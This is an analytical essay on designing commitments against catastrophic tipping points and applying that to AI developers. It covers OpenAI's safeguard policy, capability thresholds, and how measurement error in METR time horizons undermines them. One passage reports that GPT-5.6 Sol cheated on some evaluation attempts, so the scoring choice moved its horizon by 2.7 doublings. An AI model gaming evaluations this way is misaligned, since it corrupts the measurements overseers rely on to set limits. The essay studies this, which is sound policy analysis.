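*Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) works out one such case. An activity brings benefits now but adds to a stock, such as carbon in the air. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe may strike at any time. Nobody can observe whether society passed the tipping point at the very start or has yet to reach it. Each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that the danger is already active. For example, if the initial probability is 30% and an active danger would strike at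 a rate of 10% a year, the probability falls to 14% after ten years without a catastrophe.

A planner who keeps track of the record has more and more reason to protect what may still be safe. But in Guillouet and Martimort's model, successive officials each start from the same fixed belief and ignore the record. If they are too pessimistic, they overestimate the chance that the tipping point has already been crossed, and they become less careful because restraint cannot prevent a crossing that has already happened. Guillouet and Martimort show that capping the earliest actions then improves the outcome, provided that the later of the two possible tipping points is either near enough or far enough away.

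The result does not carry over easily to AI developers. The common worry is that developers will be too optimistic about their AI systems, but in the model behind this result, officials who are too confident that the tipping point lies ahead may need a minimum level of activity rather than a cap, because they hold back too much. These officials also have no commercial interests, which are the main reason to distrust a developer's discretion.

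The model is more relevant to fatalism, the belief that safeguards are pointless because the danger is already present. OpenAI's policy allows for a version of this argument. The company may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without similar safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, remains more protective than the competitor and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. Relaxing safeguards can be right, since they prevent less harm when attackers have an alternative, but OpenAI would be judging the risk of a change it stands to gain from.

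A commitment also has to refer to something people can measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. A model can reach it by speeding up research enough that, for several months, a new generation takes a fifth as long as in 2024. Critics object that measurement error could hide such an acceleration. They cite an estimate of how long training methods take to double in efficiency, whose interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

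That interval alone does not prove the critics' point, because two independent estimates with errors of this size would rarely differ by more than a factor of 2.3 by chance. But the threshold refers to a few months of progress, which are harder to measure than a trend over years. METR's time horizons show the difficulty. If they doubled every seven months in 2024, five times that pace would mean 2.1 doublings in three months, which is 1.4 more than the 0.75 expected at the more recent pace of one every four months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice between discarding attempts in which the model cheated and counting them as failures moved the horizon by 2.7 doublings, so on this measure the critics are right, at least for the first few months.

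A simpler proposal is to halt development when the 50% time horizon passes two months, or about 350 working hours, as measured by an independent body. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, which put the same model at either 3% of the limit or more than three-quarters of it, depending on the figure used. An independent body would remove the conflict of interest, but its measurements could be just as ambiguous.

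Fixing the procedure in advance would help more: the required probability, the computing budget for tests, how cheating is treated and who decides. The threshold could then move as estimates improve or get worse, and a developer could not choose a convenient way of scoring after seeing the results. Guillouet and Martimort make the related suggestion that institutions with a long memory have less need for blunt caps.

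OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based mainly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Like a fixed token budget, a limit on perplexity alone would therefore understate new models' capabilities more as those techniques improved. Outsiders cannot yet verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.
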